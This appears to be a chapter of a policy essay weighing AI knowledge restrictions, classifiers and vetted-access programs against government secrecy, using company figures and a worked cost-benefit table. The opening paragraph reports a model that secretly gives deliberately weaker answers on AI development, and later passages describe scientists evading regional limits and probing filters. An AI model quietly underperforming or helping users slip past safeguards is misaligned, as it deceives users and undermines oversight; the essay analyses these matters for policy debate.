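People without clearances cannot tell which facts would have helped them. Some AI users were in the same position when Fable 5 appeared. According to Fortune (2026), its safety documentation disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling users. Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. The model openly passed requests about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model instead.

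Even a disclosed switch between models can confuse outside reviewers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded such a switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

Knowledge removal would be harder to notice than either practice. A classifier leaves a record each time it blocks a request, but a model that was never trained on material about a family of viruses may just give a worse answer. Neither its developer nor the user would know which questions it would have answered better with that material.

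### What the developers' figures count

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. By June 2026 the company was blocking almost all biology requests to its strongest public model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it did so because its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere, and because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The company also said that a broad filter let it release the model for other purposes weeks or months sooner.

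In August the company retrained the classifier on rewritten rules that described the allowed harmless uses in more detail. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. If the new classifier still caught what it was meant to catch, about 85 percent of the original blocks had been unnecessary by the company's later standard. That is close to the Seitz Task Force's 90 percent, though the similarity is coincidental.

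The 85 percent figure leaves out much of what critics object to. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the request falls outside the subjects it means to restrict. Virology, toxicology and molecular design were still restricted, so blocking an honest vaccine designer counted as a correct decision. The figure therefore covers only the first of the two senses of overclassification, much as an inspector might check whether a document follows the classification guide but not whether the guide is too broad.

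For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that programmers could expect about 60 percent fewer safeguard interventions per session. Part of the drop came from the company's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The two announcements give percentage reductions but not the rates at which the safeguards block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell how much the change weakened protection.

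### Where the comparison breaks down

When a developer removes a subject from an AI model, scientists and people planning harm both lose a knowledgeable assistant, but they can still read the books and papers in the library. When the government classifies a report, outsiders can't read it at all. Removal therefore usually has smaller drawbacks and benefits than classification.

Restricting models holds back more research as the models become better at it. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, design proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. Most customers can't use this ability, because the public version passes such requests to another model. A biologist can learn how binding works from a library but can't get the proteins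 designed there.

Removal may also work better than government secrecy against incompetent attackers. The Seitz Task Force did not consider them a serious threat, but a capable model could give them the skills they lack. Removal should hinder them more than it hinders a state laboratory, which can consult its own experts and literature.

The dilution argument needs a different mechanism for AI models, because a model has no clerks who grow careless with trivial secrets. A broad target could weaken protection in at least three other ways, but there is little evidence for any of them.

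- Accuracy: A vague target could make a filter less accurate near the most dangerous material. But the effect can go the other way. Anthropic deliberately blocked a margin of harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would slip through.
- Testing: Suppose testers have 1,000 hours, and each hour spent on a topic has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular weakness. With 10 topics they can spend 100 hours on each and would find the weakness 87 percent of the time. With 100 topics they would find it 18 percent of the time. Real testing suffers less than this, because a trick that defeats the safeguards on one topic often works on others.
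- Users: People can move to less restricted models, where a cautious developer can no longer watch for misuse. The wide range of refusal rates in RefusalBench shows that permissive models are easy to find, but not how many people switch.

Broad rules can also give honest scientists a reason to disguise their work. The JASON scientists found similar behavior in 2004, when people marked documents too low to avoid burdensome rules. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the company could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm. The company described five cases in which working scientists had evaded its regional limits and hidden the purpose of their research. If legitimate researchers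 also learn to hide their purposes, dangerous users will be harder to pick out.

Classified documents and AI models differ most in how easily a restriction can be reversed. An official can declassify a document with a signature, but a developer who filtered a subject out of the training data must train the model further or start again to restore it. Kale and Harris point out that filtering a concept also removes its harmless uses, so a mistake about how much to filter lasts until the next model. Developers can change a classifier in weeks, as Anthropic did. Shilov and colleagues' method offers a compromise. It confines a subject to a removable part of the network, so one training run could produce a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for the public.

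Classifiers are little help once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone running the model can switch them off. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model is then one of the few protections left, and the developer cannot recall the model if the removal proves too narrow. Broad removal is therefore easier to defend for open models.

### Vetted access

Because broad restrictions do harm, companies increasingly give selected users wider access, much like a security clearance. Anthropic already let some users have models without certain classifiers in May 2025. Its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but security professionals who qualify can get three levels of wider access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A second program serves life scientists, and by November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2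 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programs as recently expanded. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and the customer's status determines which safeguards apply.

OpenAI has also limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. The same article says Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie to unlock certain features. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton compares such checks to the rules requiring banks to verify their customers.

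The best evidence that vetted access preserves useful work comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to organizations that protect important software. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The number comes from the company, and the partners would have found some of the flaws without the model. Still, if Anthropic had removed the relevant knowledge during training, nobody could have used the model to find them.

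Oppenheimer's objection that nobody knows in advance who will have the useful idea also applies to vetted access. In September 2026 only a set of American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit others, including foreign partners. A laboratory in Nigeria, where Lassa fever is a problem, was therefore excluded at that point. Small laboratories everywhere may lack the time or institutional standing to apply. Vetted access reduces the harm from a broad restriction, but the organizations that are easiest to check benefit most.

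### Assembling danger from harmless pieces

Supporters of broad targets have a good argument that does not depend on secrecy's past record. A person can sometimes assemble a dangerous method from individually harmless facts, and a capable model could do it faster. Briefly's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, designed an atomic bomb in the late 1970s from textbooks, declassified reports and inquiries to companies. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had agreed to help only on the condition that he would give Phillips no classified information.

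The journalist Howard Morland worked out the secret of the hydrogen bomb without a clearance. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes how the government tried to suppress his drawings and eventually dropped the case, raising the question of whether its own effort had confirmed the secret. A narrow AI filter could have the same weakness. If it blocked only the crucial step, anyone who probed the model would learn which step was crucial, while a broad filter would reveal less.

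Neither man built a weapon, because having a design did not give them plutonium or the other materials. Dangerous biology has fewer such physical barriers, so assembled knowledge could matter more there.

Even so, the assembly argument does not always favor a broad target. Suppose a harmful method needs five pieces of knowledge, and a model has a 90 percent chance of supplying each. The chance of getting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If the developer removes one piece so that the model can supply it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or less than 7 percent. Removing all five to the same degree would reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000, but would also remove five bodies of harmless knowledge.

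A developer who can identify a hard-to-replace piece of information can thus get most of the benefit by removing only that piece. This assumes that the user can't get it elsewhere and that no other route leads to the same result. Removing information that is in a textbook achieves little. If there are ten routes, the developer has to remove something from each, so the target is no longer as narrow.

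Intent adds to the difficulty because two people could ask the same question for opposite reasons, and a developer who can't tell them apart may block both. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they hope to protect against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from snake venom.

### What a catastrophic harm justifies

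Blocking thousands of harmless requests can be worthwhile if it prevents one attack that could cause a pandemic. Under the formula from the first section, even a tiny reduction in the chance of a harm is valuable if the harm is large enough.

But a developer choosing between a narrow target and a broad one needs to compare them with each other. Comparing the broad target only with having no restriction overstates its benefit, because the narrow target would provide some of the same protection. In the invented example below, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1 million units in one case and 10 million in the other.

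| Target | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to harmless work | Net benefit if harm is 1 million | Net benefit if harm is 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | 4 in 10,000 | 50 | 550 | 5,950 |
| Broad | 3.5 in 10,000 | 400 | 250 | 6,100 |

With the smaller harm, the broad target is better than doing nothing but much worse than the narrow one. With the larger harm, the broad target is slightly better than the narrow one. The decision depends on the additional risk that the broad target removes, assumed here to be half a chance in 10,000, which nobody has measured. If widening the target removes no additional risk, it isn't justified, however large the harm.

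The size of the catastrophe also affects how much harm a restriction can do. The virology it blocks includes work on vaccines and treatments, so a broad restriction could make a natural pandemic, or an attack planned without AI, more deadly. If the broad target in the example delayed a vaccine and added 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe of the same size, it would be worse than the narrow target at both sizes of harm.

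The advantage of a broad filter may also shrink over time. Anthropic justified its broad filter partly by saying that Fable 5 could provide help not available elsewhere. Once other developers release models that give the same help, the filter protects less but restricts Anthropic's customers as much as before. A broad filter is easier to justify if it has a review date, particularly when the developer can loosen it without retraining the whole model.

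### Restricting narrow classes of data

Another option is to restrict access to the most dangerous data, so that fewer developers can train on them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels according to how much they would help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, with tighter restrictions at the higher levels. Most biological data would stay open.

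This approach resembles the advice to put high fences around narrow areas, and it has a better scientific basis than a ban on a whole subject. Narath's group found in the 1990s that secrets last longest when they are hard to reproduce. Unlike general principles of virology, measurements of how particular mutations change a virus's spread may fit that description, because they require special laboratories and years of work.

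The alternative, excluding a whole class of organisms, is simpler to apply. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, an open model of DNA. That category includes dangerous human viruses, but also harmless ones that doctors use to deliver gene therapy.

Data restrictions can also do what a single developer cannot, which is to keep the data from every company and from people training models at home. But they are much closer to ordinary classification than knowledge removal is, because they also shut out scientists who want to check the data, whereas a filtered model leaves the original paper open to them. The old objection that secrecy leaves too few reviewers then applies almost unchanged, and the people who run the system would have to decide which scientists may see the data.
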